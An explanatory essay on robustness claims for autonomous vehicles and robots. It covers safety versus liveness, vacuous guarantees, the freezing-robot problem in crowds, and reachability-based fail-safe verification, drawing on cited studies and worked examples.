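# Robustness claims for autonomous systems: why guarantees over every environment fail, and what can be claimed instead

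## What a robustness claim says and how it can be empty

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts without a person directing each move, such as a driverless car, a delivery drone or a warehouse robot. The people who build, buy and license these systems want to know how they will behave in untested conditions, and "robustness" is the usual word for behaving well in them. A robustness claim is a claim that a system keeps some desirable property while its environment varies. The environment is everything outside the system that affects the outcome. A driverless car's environment includes other drivers, pedestrians, weather, the road surface, phone networks and whatever reaches its cameras.

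Some robustness claims are true but worthless. A car that nobody ever switches on causes no crash by driving, whether in snow, in rush hour, among drunk drivers or in any other possible environment, but it also takes nobody anywhere. Weast (2020) similarly remarks in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, a paper from the chip maker Intel, that the safest automated vehicle would be one that "never leaves the garage".

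### Three choices in every claim

Written out, a robustness claim has this form:

$$\text{for every environment } e \text{ in the set } E,\ \text{system } S \text{ has property } P \text{ in } e.$$

A statement of this form is a guarantee, E is its environment set, and the part that fixes E is the environmental claim (which has nothing to do with ecology). Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe formal verification, the practice of proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, in the same three terms. A verifier takes a model of the system, a model of the environment and a property, and answers yes or no. With a "no" it typically supplies a counterexample, a run of the system in which the property fails. Their environment model is a single object, but in the usual case it permits many behaviours, so it does the work of a set.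 (For systems that learn from data, the computer scientist Jeannette Wing puts data distributions in the environment's place.)

Each letter affects what is being claimed, and changing one often forces a change to another. For example, P cannot be that a moving car will never be in a collision, because someone else can always drive into it. Thierry Fraichard, a roboticist at the French institute Inria, proposes a weaker property called passive motion safety, which requires that if a collision is unavoidable, the vehicle will be at rest when it happens. His motto is "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing." Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, prove this property for a broad class of robot controllers, but point out that a robot can satisfy it by stopping where an oncoming vehicle can no longer avoid hitting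 it. They therefore also prove a stronger property, which requires the robot to leave others enough room to brake.

Proving the weaker property requires only an upper limit on how fast obstacles move. Proving the stronger one also requires a lower limit on how hard they can brake and an upper limit on their reaction time, so the stronger P is proved for a smaller E.

### Safety properties and task requirements

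The unused car fully meets one kind of requirement and completely fails another. The distinction comes from the theory of concurrent programs. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if all its runs are in the set.

A safety property is a requirement that some bad thing never happens. Formally, if a run $\sigma$ violates P, there is a point $i$ by which the harm is done and nothing afterwards can repair it:

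$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ states of the run and $\beta$ is any continuation. A liveness property is a requirement that some good thing eventually happens. Here no finite beginning $\alpha$ is ever beyond repair:

$$\forall \alpha\ \exists \beta:\ \alpha\beta \in P.$$

Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Any full specification for a car can therefore be split into what the car must never do and what it must eventually do, though either part may be trivial.

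A later version of the definition shows most clearly why a system can satisfy the forbidding part by doing nothing. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) defines safety over finite histories of events and requires every earlier stage of a safe history to be safe too. Every history starts from the empty one, in which nothing has happened yet. So if any history is safe, the empty history is safe, and a system that could stay there forever would never break the rule. In the same text's example of calls and arrivals, safety requires that a call precede every arrival, and liveness requires that an arrival eventually follow every call. A taxi that never leaves the depot meets the safety requirement but fails the liveness requirement if anyone calls.

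A system that does nothing can still violate a safety property, because it cannot stop the rest of the world from acting or time from passing. A lorry can hit a parked car, so an unused car may well violate "is never in a collision". That is why the example has to read "causes no crash by driving". *Safety and Liveness Properties* (2020), an essay on software modelling in the newsletter Computer Things, says that a system that does nothing satisfies all safety properties. This claim is too broad, because the essay's own list of safety properties includes "respond within 100ms", which such a system violates. The essay is right to list it as a safety property, since once 100ms have passed without a response, nothing that happens later can repair the failure.

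For robustness claims, the useful distinction is whether a system can meet a requirement by doing nothing, which differs slightly from the logicians' distinction. "Safety property" can keep its usual meaning, a requirement that something bad never happens. Inaction often satisfies such a requirement, but not always. A task requirement is a requirement that something useful happens, with or without a deadline, and inaction fails it. "Get the passenger to the station by nine" is a task requirement, even though Alpern and Schneider's definition classes it as a safety property.

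Adding a task requirement is harder than it sounds. In *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018) try to define one for cars on a straight road. They observe that safety alone is too easy to satisfy: if nobody can obey the driving policy, every run that obeys it is safe, because there are no such runs. They therefore also require that cars be able to follow the policy, even with small deviations. A policy that moves no car meets both requirements. They remark in passing, without a theorem, that it would count as "∞-robust safe and live", which is as close as the formal literature here comes to the unused car. To exclude it, they suggest requiring every car's position to grow without bound. A policy that moves one car at a time can still satisfy this, so they also suggest requiring that there always be later periods in which all the cars are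 moving. They conclude that no formal procedure settles which conditions are right, and that this has to be decided by experience or simulation.

A task requirement also limits how broad E can be. Mitsch and colleagues note that a controller that never moves is trivially safe, and one that heads straight for the goal and ignores every obstacle is trivially live. Their safety proofs allow obstacles to move in any way below a known speed. A proof that the robot reaches its goal can't allow this much freedom, because an obstacle could block the robot's path and then block each new path it plans. To prove arrival, they have to restrict how obstacles behave, for example by assuming that an obstacle may stand in the way for a while but not forever.

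### Three ways to claim nothing

A guarantee is vacuous if it is true but gives no information about useful operation. This happens when either the system does nothing or the guarantee's conditions never hold. A claim can also be empty because nobody has specified what it covers, which leaves it neither true nor false.

Suppose first that E includes every possible environment. Vice quotes Fraichard's point that the real world always contains unknown moving obstacles, and that it is always possible to find a situation where a collision will happen. A car that must rule out every crash another driver could cause while it is moving will stay parked. In practice, a car becomes gradually less useful as E widens. Weast describes an automated car surrounded by other vehicles in the middle lane at rush hour. It cannot escape a driver who means to hit it, so a car with an absolute duty to avoid collisions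 could never use that lane. A car that must never hit the vehicle ahead, in any environment, must always leave enough room in case that vehicle brakes as hard as a race car. Mobileye, which sells driving systems and so has an interest in how much they must guard against, gives the example of a street with parked cars on both sides. Human drivers don't crawl along such a street in case a child shoots out on a fast electric bike, but the safest car would, and it would block the street. An E that is too wide also undermines verification. Seshia and colleagues warn that an environment model with more behaviours than can really occur is likely to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless.

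The opposite mistake is to leave E out. If a maker advertises a car as "robust in general" and it crashes on ice, the maker can reply that "general" did not include ice. Nothing could refute the claim, because there is no environment to which it definitely applies. *Algorithmic Robustness* (Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues, 2023) quotes a definition from the standards body ISO, under which a robust system maintains its level of performance "under a variety of circumstances". The definition does not specify which circumstances. Read literally, it also counts the unused car as robust, since a performance of zero is easy to maintain. Jensen and colleagues plainly intend more than that, since their own example is a car that continues to operate effectively in conditions its designers did not foresee. They also treat robustness as relative, so that one system can be more robust than another, but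 this comparison still needs an E. If one car copes better with rain and another with low sun, we have to decide how much rain and how much sun to count before we can say which is more robust.

E can also be defined exactly but be too small. A commuter's car whose guarantee holds only on dry, empty roads in perfect light may never drive a mile in those conditions. The guarantee is then vacuously true, like any statement about all the members of an empty set. For some systems, though, a small E is enough. Scientific American's *To Make Autonomous Vehicles Safe, We Have to Rethink "Autonomous" and "Safe"* points out that a monorail is fully autonomous and that nobody would be impressed if a car company declared victory with one. A monorail's environment set is tiny, but the train always operates within it, so a guarantee over that set can be perfectly good, even though the same guarantee would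 be worthless for a city car.

### What a good environmental claim has to do

Engineers have standard terms for specifying E and for what a system does at its limits. An assumption is a condition the environment must meet for the guarantee to apply. Some assumptions are so basic that people forget them. The online essay *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* observes that no one is going to verify Newtonian physics, so a proof establishes that if Newtonian physics is correct, the car will not crash in a particular situation. An operational design domain, or ODD, is the written list of conditions under which designers intend a system to work, such as types of road, weather and speeds. A fallback is what the system does when it can no longer continue its task. According to the National Academies' *Driverless Motor Vehicles* (2021), the two common fallbacks for cars are pulling off to the side of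 the road and stopping in the lane, and neither is always the safest option.

A good environmental claim must be falsifiable, meaning that someone could in principle find an environment in E where the property fails. It must also leave the system able to work, and E must cover the conditions the system will actually meet.

Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* describes how computer scientist Sayan Mitra's team proves that vehicles with imperfect machine perception stay safe as long as the errors stay within a specified range. The article compares this to driving with an imprecise speedometer. A driver who knows that the speedometer is never wrong by more than 5 miles per hour can avoid speeding by keeping the needle 5 below the limit. If L is the limit and d is the largest error the claim allows for, the needle may go up to L − d. On a 30 mph road, an allowance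 of 5 lets the needle reach 25, which is still a usable speed. An allowance of 30 keeps the needle at 0, so the car can't move. An allowance of zero lets the needle reach 30, but the guarantee then doesn't cover any imprecise speedometer.

The example also separates two kinds of failure. Suppose the driver follows the rule and the car still speeds. If the instrument was wrong by 4, the guarantee was false. If it was wrong by 7, the failure does not disprove the guarantee, because E did not include that car. Only the second failure is a reason to widen E, which would mean driving more slowly.

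Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, reach much the same view from the perspective of safety auditing. They write that measuring an AI system's overall robustness is generally impractical, but becomes feasible once robustness means resistance to specific, well-defined conditions. These conditions would include fog and heavy rain for a driverless train in open country, but generally not for a vehicle that never leaves a factory hall. They concede that specifying an operating domain adequately is itself hard, since how much detail it needs is still a matter of research.

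People who work on autonomous systems have proposed five main kinds of robustness claim. The first covers the worst case that is physically possible. The second holds only under stated assumptions. The third is a probability, and the fourth compares the system with the best that anyone could have done in the same environment. For the fifth, they take a finished system and compute where its guarantee holds. They disagree about whether stopping is a safe response to the unexpected, and about whether anyone can describe a real environment well enough to check that the system is still in it.

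## The argument that a guarantee over every environment forces inaction

All five kinds of claim are responses to the argument that only a system that does nothing can satisfy a guarantee over every possible environment, and that in some cases no system can. The argument is easiest to follow as a game between two players, which is how computer scientists who generate controllers automatically from a written specification treat the task.

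### The game

In *Dynamic Hierarchical Reactive Controller Synthesis*, Schmuck and Majumdar (2015) set up such a game for a robot in a six-storey office building. They divide each floor into cells. The system's state is the cell the robot is in, and the environment's state is the set of cells that obstacles occupy. In each round the environment player moves the obstacles, and then the robot moves to an adjacent free cell. A strategy for the robot is a rule that gives its next move for every possible history of the game. The environment player also has strategies, and one strategy from each player determines the entire play. The robot's strategy wins if that play has the required property P.

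One environment, as the word has been used so far, corresponds to one strategy of the environment player. Write W(e) for the set of robot strategies that win against environment e. A guarantee over E needs a strategy that wins against every environment in E:

$$W(E)=\bigcap_{e\in E}W(e),\qquad\text{so}\qquad E\subseteq E'\;\Rightarrow\;W(E')\subseteq W(E).$$

Each environment added to E puts one more condition on the strategy. Enlarging E can therefore remove winning strategies but never add any.

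A guarantee over every environment is false if even one environment defeats the robot's strategy. The designer therefore has to plan as if an opponent had read the robot's program and then chosen the environment, even if nobody in the environment is hostile.

Let P be "causes no crash by driving". An unused car satisfies P in every environment, so inaction stays in W(E) however large E becomes. Any other strategy stays only until E includes an environment in which it fails. If every strategy that ever moves the car causes a crash in some possible environment, then inaction is the only strategy that satisfies P in all possible environments. If P is instead "is never in a collision", even a parked car can fail, so W(E) is empty when E includes every possible environment. The specification is then unrealizable, meaning that no system can meet it in every allowed environment.

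A strategy can mix waiting and moving. A car that pulled out only when no other road user could reach it would also meet the guarantee, though such a moment might never come. The argument rules out only moves that could lead to a crash in some environment in E, but on a public road nearly every move could.

*Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming* (Vermaelen and Holvoet, 2023) shows the same loss of options for a robot on a five-by-five grid. The outer cells are unsafe, perhaps because they lie next to a staircase. The robot can move up, down, left or right, but a move may land it in either of two other cells instead of the intended one. The planning program accepts a move only if every possible outcome is safe, so many cells have no acceptable move. Because the program must assign a move to every cell, it returns no plan unless the user adds assumptions that exclude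 those cells. The robot has no option to stay where it is. If it did, staying would be the only acceptable action in any safe cell where every move is risky.

### A pedestrian who may dash out

In this constructed example, the assumed environment determines when a car can move. A car of length L = 4.5 m drives at constant speed v past a pedestrian who stands d metres to the side of its path. At any moment, the pedestrian may dash straight across at speed p, reaching the car's path after T = d/p seconds. The car's system needs r = 0.5 s to react and can then brake at b = 8 m/s². The car must never make contact with the pedestrian, even along its side.

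Let s be the distance from the front bumper to the line along which the pedestrian would run. If the dash begins now, the car can stop short of the line when

$$s \ge vr+\frac{v^2}{2b},$$

and it can get its whole length past the line in time when

$$s \le vT-L.$$

The pedestrian chooses the moment, so at every value of s the car must be able to do at least one of these. That requires the two ranges to meet:

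$$\frac{v^2}{2b}-v(T-r)+L\le 0.$$

The left-hand side is smallest at v = b(T − r), where it equals L − b(T − r)²/2. No speed therefore works unless T − r is at least √(2L/b), which is √1.125, or about 1.06 s. With the reaction time added, the pedestrian must be at least 1.56 s away from the car's path. That is about 3.1 m for a pedestrian moving at 2 m/s, a brisk walk, and about 15.6 m for one moving at 10 m/s, the speed of a top sprinter or a fast electric bike. If the pedestrian is any closer, the car has to stop before the line and wait.

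At exactly 3.1 m, only a speed of about 8.5 m/s (31 km/h) works. A slower car also fails, because it spends longer across the line, where the pedestrian can run into its side. If the requirement is only that the front of the car never hits the pedestrian, the condition becomes v ≤ 2b(T − r), which does not depend on L, and driving more slowly is always acceptable as long as T exceeds r. The table gives both versions for the same car.

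| Assumed top speed of the pedestrian | Closest pedestrian the car can pass without any contact | Highest speed 3 m from a pedestrian, if only the front counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 3.1 m | 16 m/s (58 km/h) |
| 3 m/s | 4.7 m | 8 m/s (29 km/h) |
| 5 m/s | 7.8 m | 1.6 m/s (6 km/h) |
| 10 m/s | 15.6 m | none |

The example assumes that the pedestrian has no width, runs in a straight line and never hesitates, that the road is dry, and that the car can't swerve or accelerate out of the way. If the car could accelerate at a = 3 m/s² after the reaction time, the 1.06 s would become √(2L/(a + b)), or about 0.90 s, and the 3.1 m would fall to about 2.8 m. Varying the speed on the approach gains nothing further, because there must still be some moment at which the car can both stop short and get clear, and the condition applies to its speed at that moment.

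Engineers can measure L, r and b on a test track, but p is an assumption about people, and the permitted speed depends heavily on it. With a pedestrian four metres away who never exceeds 2 m/s, the stricter requirement allows any constant speed from about 13 to 74 km/h. If the pedestrian can reach 2.6 m/s, a slow jog, it allows none. If E puts no limit on p, the distance 1.56p has no limit either, so the car must stay parked whenever there is a pedestrian anywhere within reach of the road.

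### Robots that freeze in crowds

Roboticists have run into a version of this problem. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes it as the "freezing robot" problem. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planning program classes every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. *Frozone* (2020), which also deals with robots in pedestrian crowds, defines the problem as occurring when the collision-avoidance software finds that every possible velocity may lead to a collision.

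Part of the cause is that predictions get worse the further ahead they look. In his doctoral thesis, Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, explains this with the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects. The filter represents uncertainty about a person's position and velocity as a matrix Σ. With no new measurements, each step into the future changes it to

$$\Sigma_{t+1}=A\Sigma_tA^{\top}+FWF^{\top},$$

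where A carries the present estimate forward and the W term adds the random accelerations a person might make. That second term enters again at every step, so the region where each person might be keeps growing. In a crowd the regions soon overlap. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) describes the result as a union of overly conservative predictions that blocks every movement open to the robot.

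In the game, E grows with every second of prediction until no strategy that involves moving is left. These planners froze even though they did not have to win in every environment. They weighed probable collisions against the length of the path, so the problem arises under requirements much weaker than an absolute guarantee.

Several groups tried to solve this problem by predicting people better. Some built more detailed models of how individuals walk. Others held the predicted uncertainty at a small fixed value, reasoning that the robot would soon take new measurements and replan. Trautman argues that no such improvement can be enough. Suppose the planner knows exactly where each of n people will walk, and scores each robot path by its length plus a penalty for each collision with a person's path, so that lower scores are better. Because the floor stays the same size, adding a person can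 never lower the best available score and may raise it. He concludes that this score rises without bound as n grows, which assumes that the walkers eventually fill the floor.

His simpler example doesn't need that step. When people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave no gap, so a robot that predicts those paths perfectly has to go all the way round the group. Real people would have moved apart to let it through. Perfect prediction has reduced E to a single environment, but one in which people ignore the robot. So shrinking E helps only if a moving robot can succeed in the environments that remain.

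### What modelling cooperation changed

The remedy that Trautman proposes is to predict the robot and the people together. His model gives each person, and the robot, a probability distribution over smooth paths. It then multiplies these distributions by a factor for every pair and every moment,

$$1-\alpha\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2h^2}\right),$$

where d is the distance between the two, h sets how much room they keep and α, between 0.9 and 0.99, sets how strongly they avoid each other. The factor is close to 1 when the two are far apart and falls to between 0.01 and 0.1 when they are in the same place. Sets of paths that run into each other therefore become very improbable. In the most probable joint outcome everyone bends a little around everyone else, and the robot follows its own part of it.

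He rejected a model in which people always give way to the robot, because it would make the robot aggressive and possibly dangerous. In the joint model, if a person keeps coming, the measurements gradually outweigh the expectation that they will yield, and the robot goes around them.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested the idea in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. A wheeled robot had to travel six metres between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain, through whatever crowd was there. Overhead cameras tracked the customers, and the planner received the five tracks most likely to lead to a collision. People in a crowd hardly noticed the first version of the robot, so the team gave it a torso-sized body, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. Over about three months they attempted about 800 runs and completed 488. A run counted as unsafe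 if the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. An operator then stopped the robot.

The planner that predicted each person separately was unsafe in 63% of its 126 runs. A planner that used the same individual predictions but added cooperation was unsafe in 19% of 108 runs. A simpler cooperative planner, which did not model where customers were heading, was unsafe in 28% of 89 runs, so it did better than the planner without cooperation despite its cruder individual predictions. The planner without cooperation often failed to find a way through the crowd and crept along the walls, where the robot's steering was too imprecise to avoid collisions.

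The headline comparison overstates the cooperative planners' advantage, though, because they ran in thinner crowds. Trautman and colleagues divide their results into bands by crowd density. The planner without cooperation made 58 of its 126 runs in the four densest bands, while the better cooperative planner made only 21 of its 108 runs there. If the cooperative planners had met the same mix of densities as the planner without cooperation, with their own failure rate in each band, they would have been unsafe in roughly 32% and 42% of runs, compared with 63% for the planner without cooperation. That is still a clear advantage, but it is a factor of two at best, while the paper reports more than three. Above 0.8 people per square metre, every autonomous planner that kept moving failed consistently. The operator also walked within a few metres of the robot, which the team concede probably affected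 how the crowd behaved.

The same experiment included a simple reactive planner, which comes close to the unused car. It drove straight towards the goal at the highest speed that would avoid a collision, looking half a second ahead, which was the time the robot needed to stop. Its designers tuned it to be as aggressive as possible while always remaining safe, and it had no unsafe runs. In sparse crowds it stayed safe while moving towards the goal, but when the density exceeded 0.55 people per square metre, it stayed safe by standing still until the crowd thinned.

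### Where the freezing problem stands in 2026

Freezing is still a problem for planners that treat predictions as hard limits. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction, which sets the size of each uncertainty region from the predictor's past errors so that the regions contain the pedestrian's true position at a chosen rate. The paper's simulations include a rival planner that forbids the robot to enter those regions. The rival seldom collided, but against a flow of eight pedestrians it took over 100 seconds, compared with 39 for the paper's own planner, and its success rate fell to zero because it ran out of time. In another test, its regions repeatedly grew to infinite size after the pedestrians' behaviour shifted.

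Their own planner treats the regions as penalties when it proposes a path and then checks the path against them separately. If the path fails the check, the program tries a small set of alternatives such as holding position, slowing or turning while braking, and finally a plain stop. Sometimes even the stop fails, because a pedestrian may walk into the robot. The guarantee allows for this openly. If V marks the moments when the robot is too close to someone, then over a run of length N

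$$\text{share of }V\;\le\;\delta+\rho_N+\text{share of }B+\text{share of }U,$$

where δ is the chosen error rate, ρ shrinks towards zero in long runs, B marks moments when the robot's sensors missed a pedestrian and U marks moments when no available action, braking included, passed the check. The bound is true in any crowd. In a crowd so dense that nothing ever passes the check, U accounts for every moment and the bound gives no information.

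In tests with up to twelve pedestrians, Guo and colleagues report success in at least 80% of runs and collisions in at most 10%. These figures are rough because each setting had only ten runs, and a second test of the full planner in one of those settings had collisions in 20% of runs.

Others have reduced freezing by giving up the guarantee. In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) trained a robot by trial and error in a simulated three-by-three-metre arena. They compared it with ORCA, a geometric planner that looks for collision-free velocities and assumes that each neighbour will help avoid collisions. With 11 pedestrians, both reached the goal without a collision in about 95% of runs. With 21, more than the trained robot had met in training, it succeeded in 86.4% of runs and ORCA in 74.8%, even though ORCA had the exact position and velocity of everyone in the arena.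 ORCA also froze more often as the crowd grew, so assuming cooperation does not prevent freezing when there is too little room.

The trained policy was stationary less than 1% of the time and reached the goal in at least 98% of runs. In the densest crowd, it reached the goal without a collision in 86.4% of runs, so in roughly one run in eight it reached the goal after hitting somebody. Training penalised closeness to people less as the crowd grew denser, because a penalty summed over every neighbour would otherwise have made standing still score best. When Zhang and colleagues removed that adjustment, collision-free success fell to 80.4%. These are good results for a simulation in which pedestrians follow fixed rules, but they are measured frequencies, with no stated set of environments over which they hold.

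### The two conditions the argument needs

The argument assumes that the environment can behave in the worst possible way and that inaction satisfies the guaranteed property. If either assumption is false, the argument no longer holds or leads to a different conclusion.

Real environments are partly constrained. Pedestrians have a top speed, and people in a cafeteria usually step aside. Once E reflects such limits, some moving strategies can win again, as the car does when it passes a walker four metres away. The guarantee is then only as good as the evidence that people won't run faster than p, or that they will make room. Some limits don't help. Knowing that other cars can't exceed 200 km/h doesn't protect Weast's boxed-in car, because a neighbour can ram it at any speed.

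If inaction fails P, no strategy can guarantee P in every environment. Schmuck and Majumdar give the example of an employee who keeps an office door closed forever. If the robot's task includes entering that office, no strategy can succeed. They call the demand to win against any environment "too stringent" for most applications, and build controllers that need to win only against likely behaviour. The same problem arises when a program picks the hardest possible mazes for training a robot and may pick mazes with no way through. A designer who asks only for safety may get a system that passes every check and does nothing. If the designer also specifies the task, an empty W(E) shows before anything is built that the specification is too demanding.

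However, adding a task requirement does not always expose a stuck system. When Schmuck and Majumdar's assumptions fail, their robot may wait at the closed door indefinitely. However long it has waited, it has not yet violated its specification, because the task has no deadline and the door might still open. Adding a deadline, such as "within ten minutes", lets an observer tell when the robot has failed.

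Inaction can also do harm and so violate a safety property. In *The Irrational Machine*, a preprint about planning programs in small grid worlds, Howard (2025) lists "paralysis" among the programs' faults and gives overly wide collision margins as one cause, since they can rule out every first step. He notes that a robot that stays still for too long may allow harm, and he counts the time taken to reach someone in need as a measure of safety. A driverless taxi that stalls in front of a fire engine does harm in the same way. If P includes reaching a casualty in time, a rescue robot has no winning strategy over every environment, because in some of them rubble blocks every route. Its makers can offer a guarantee only if they state which environments it excludes.

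## The case for keeping the worst case, bounded by physics and backed by a fallback

Many engineers still make claims about "every environment" but shrink the set of environments, E. They limit it to what other road users could physically do in the next few seconds, often excluding whatever traffic law forbids. They then require the vehicle always to have a fallback that works in every one of these cases.

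### Why its holders want a worst case

Defenders of worst-case guarantees object to testing mainly because it can't cover the rare events that kill people. *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* (Pek, Koschi and Althoff) cites an estimate that self-driving cars need 440 million km of test driving to show, with 95% confidence, that they outperform human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars would have to drive day and night for 12.5 years, and start again after every major software change. The paper also counts about 10⁸² distinct traffic situations, assuming ten other road users, five lanes and 20 possible values for each variable. Most of these are nearly identical to others in the count, so the mileage estimate is the better argument. *Safe AI for CPS* (Fulton and Platzer), which concerns cyber-physical systems, or machines under software control, also calls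 safety through testing alone intractable. It argues that formal verification reduces the testing burden by ruling out large classes of errors at design time.

Security is another reason to keep the worst case. A crash rate reflects how often bad conditions arise by chance, but an attacker can create them deliberately. Suppose two cars each average one crash per 10 million km. One car's crashes have nothing in common, while the other's all happen when a van with a certain paint pattern crosses its path. Anyone who learns of the pattern can make the second car crash at will. Manheim's essay *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* lists threats of this kind, including hidden stop signs, paint that stops sensors from recognising a vehicle, and drivers who exploit the car's own rules.

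A worst-case proof covers every attack that stays inside E, because it relies on limits, such as how hard a car can brake, and not on estimates of how likely anything is. The kind of limit matters because an attacker can easily ignore a traffic rule but can't make a lorry accelerate faster than its engine allows. An attacker who can't cause a crash may still be able to force the car to the roadside repeatedly, which the essay counts as a nuisance and not a safety problem.

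### From reachable positions to an escape route

Reachability analysis computes every state that a system could get into. For another road user, the calculation starts from the set X₀ of states it may be in now, given measurement error, and the set U of things it may do, such as braking or accelerating up to some limit. The reachable set at time t is

$$R(t)=\{\,x(t)\;:\;x(0)\in X_0,\ u(s)\in U \text{ for all } s\le t\,\},$$

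where x(t) is the state that the start x(0) and the actions u lead to. Adding the road user's length and width gives its occupancy set, which is all the ground it might cover at time t. If the car's own occupancy never overlaps anyone else's, nothing that E permits can produce a collision.

These sets grow quickly. Pek and colleagues assume other vehicles can brake or accelerate at up to 8 m/s². After one second, such a vehicle could be 4 m ahead of or behind where it would be at constant speed. After three seconds, it could be 36 m ahead or behind, unless it has stopped or reached its top speed. Over a long enough horizon, the sets block the whole road and the autonomous car freezes, as robots do in crowds.

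One remedy is to shrink the sets by assuming that drivers follow traffic rules. Besides the limit on acceleration, Pek and colleagues assume that nobody drives backwards in a lane, that nobody accelerates beyond a given speed, and that drivers change only into lanes running in the same direction.

The other remedy is to verify less of the plan. An ordinary planner looks far ahead and assumes that other road users will do the most likely thing. The verification software takes only the opening part of that plan and checks that an emergency manoeuvre is still available at its end. This manoeuvre, the fail-safe trajectory, must avoid every occupancy set and finish in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a permitted place or following at a safe distance. The car can then join moving traffic without knowing what other road users will do, because it has a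 safe manoeuvre for anything E allows them to do.

### One planning cycle

Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe how a car repeats this check while driving:

1. Sensors supply the type, position and speed of each nearby obstacle, with the measurement uncertainty. From these the software computes the occupancy sets.
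2. A motion planner of any kind, including one based on machine learning, proposes an intended motion.
3. The software finds the latest moment on that motion at which an escape is still certain to exist.
4. From that moment it plans the fail-safe trajectory. It tries braking first, and if braking can't keep the car clear of every occupancy set, it tries swerving into the next lane.
5. If this succeeds, the software joins the opening part of the intended motion to the fail-safe trajectory, and the car may follow the result. If it fails, the car stays on the plan from the previous cycle, including that plan's emergency ending.

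The proof is by induction. The car starts at a standstill, which counts as safe. In each later cycle it has either a new verified plan or the previous one, which already allowed for everything in E. Even a computer failure need not be dangerous, because the last verified plan is stored in separate memory. The car carries out the emergency ending only if it reaches the branching point without a new plan, and it returns to normal driving once it has a new verified plan.

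A car whose first plan never passes the check stays parked, which still satisfies the guarantee. So only measurement can show whether the method avoids this kind of paralysis.

### How often the fallback takes over

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff, 2020) reports the best-known test. Their university, TUM, describes the software in *Security software for autonomous vehicles*. It looks three to six seconds ahead and covers every movement that road users could make while obeying traffic regulations. To save time, it uses simplified motion models that err on the side of caution by giving road users more freedom of movement than they really have. The team tested it in a simulation built from data recorded on drives in Munich. Althoff reports that it prevented accidents and brought the car to a safe stop in emergencies,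 without reducing driving performance. TUM doesn't report how often the emergency manoeuvre took over.

Pek and Althoff do give one, from their related study with a BMW test car. They first ran 127 experiments on the road. In one, they replaced the planner with a deliberately bad one that chose random speeds and weaved, and put a foam car in the BMW's lane. The fail-safe trajectory stopped the BMW just short of the foam car. In others, the BMW swerved around a simulated vehicle that cut in and braked, and around a foam pedestrian. It had no collisions, though the sharpest swerve subjected the occupants to a sideways acceleration of 4.8 m/s², about half that of gravity.

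For ordinary traffic, they recorded a human driver on four trips along a 17 km commuter route and worked out afterwards whether the software would have accepted the driver's inputs. On the trip with the most rejections, 101 of 6,157 checks failed, or 1.64%. They reviewed these failures by hand and judged 47 rejections justified and 54 false alarms.

| Cause of the failed check | Number | Judgement |
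|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | justified |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly in the lane | 3 | justified |
| Software had no right-of-way rules | 33 | false alarm |
| Program failed to find an escape that existed | 14 | false alarm |
| Another vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | false alarm |

The trips averaged 23 minutes, so this is roughly four failed checks a minute, although one incident can cause several in a row. All seven map failures came from a single vehicle entering a parking area. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30%.

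Pek and Althoff conclude that their method does not make a car overly conservative, but their evidence supports only a weaker claim. The software never applied the brakes, so we don't know how the drivers behind would have reacted or whether the car would have missed its gap in the traffic. In the 26 cases of close following, a car that followed the software's commands would also have left a longer gap than this driver did, and the 1.64% doesn't include the resulting loss of progress.

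Comfort and progress also conflict. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains that a gentle fallback takes longer, so the software must predict further ahead, the occupancy sets grow, and the car drives more cautiously. Stopping from 50 km/h takes about 7 seconds at 2 m/s² and less than 2 seconds at 8 m/s². The paper compromises on 4 m/s², which takes about 3.5 seconds.

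Later work applies the same check to other planners. In *SanDRA* (2025), a large language model proposes driving decisions. The system uses the most likely movements of other cars to discard decisions that would break traffic rules, but relies on full occupancy sets for safety and computes fail-safe manoeuvres in parallel. Gould, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning*, compute guaranteed outer limits on the reachable sets during driving, without the heavy advance computation that a comparable planner needs. They report over 99% fewer safety violations in a racing simulation and no crashes with a model car, though a racetrack involves a much smaller E than a city street.

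### A simple supervisor for a capable driver

Pek and colleagues' prototype modules contain only a few thousand lines of code, few enough for other programs to check, but nobody can fully verify the neural networks that do much of the work in a modern driving system. The two-layer design therefore lets a capable but unverified controller drive and a simple verified one overrule it. As Manheim points out, the simple layer only restricts what the unverified controller can do and does not make it a safe driver.

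Simplex, an older fallback design common in aircraft stability control, switches to a complete backup controller when the system approaches an unsafe state. A complete backup for a car would have to duplicate most of the driving software. In *Synergistic Redundancy*, Bansal, Yu and colleagues (2022) therefore limit their safety layer to detecting obstacles that the main software has missed and braking. They chose missed obstacles because their earlier survey had found this fault, confirmed or suspected, in every fatal collision involving autonomous driving.

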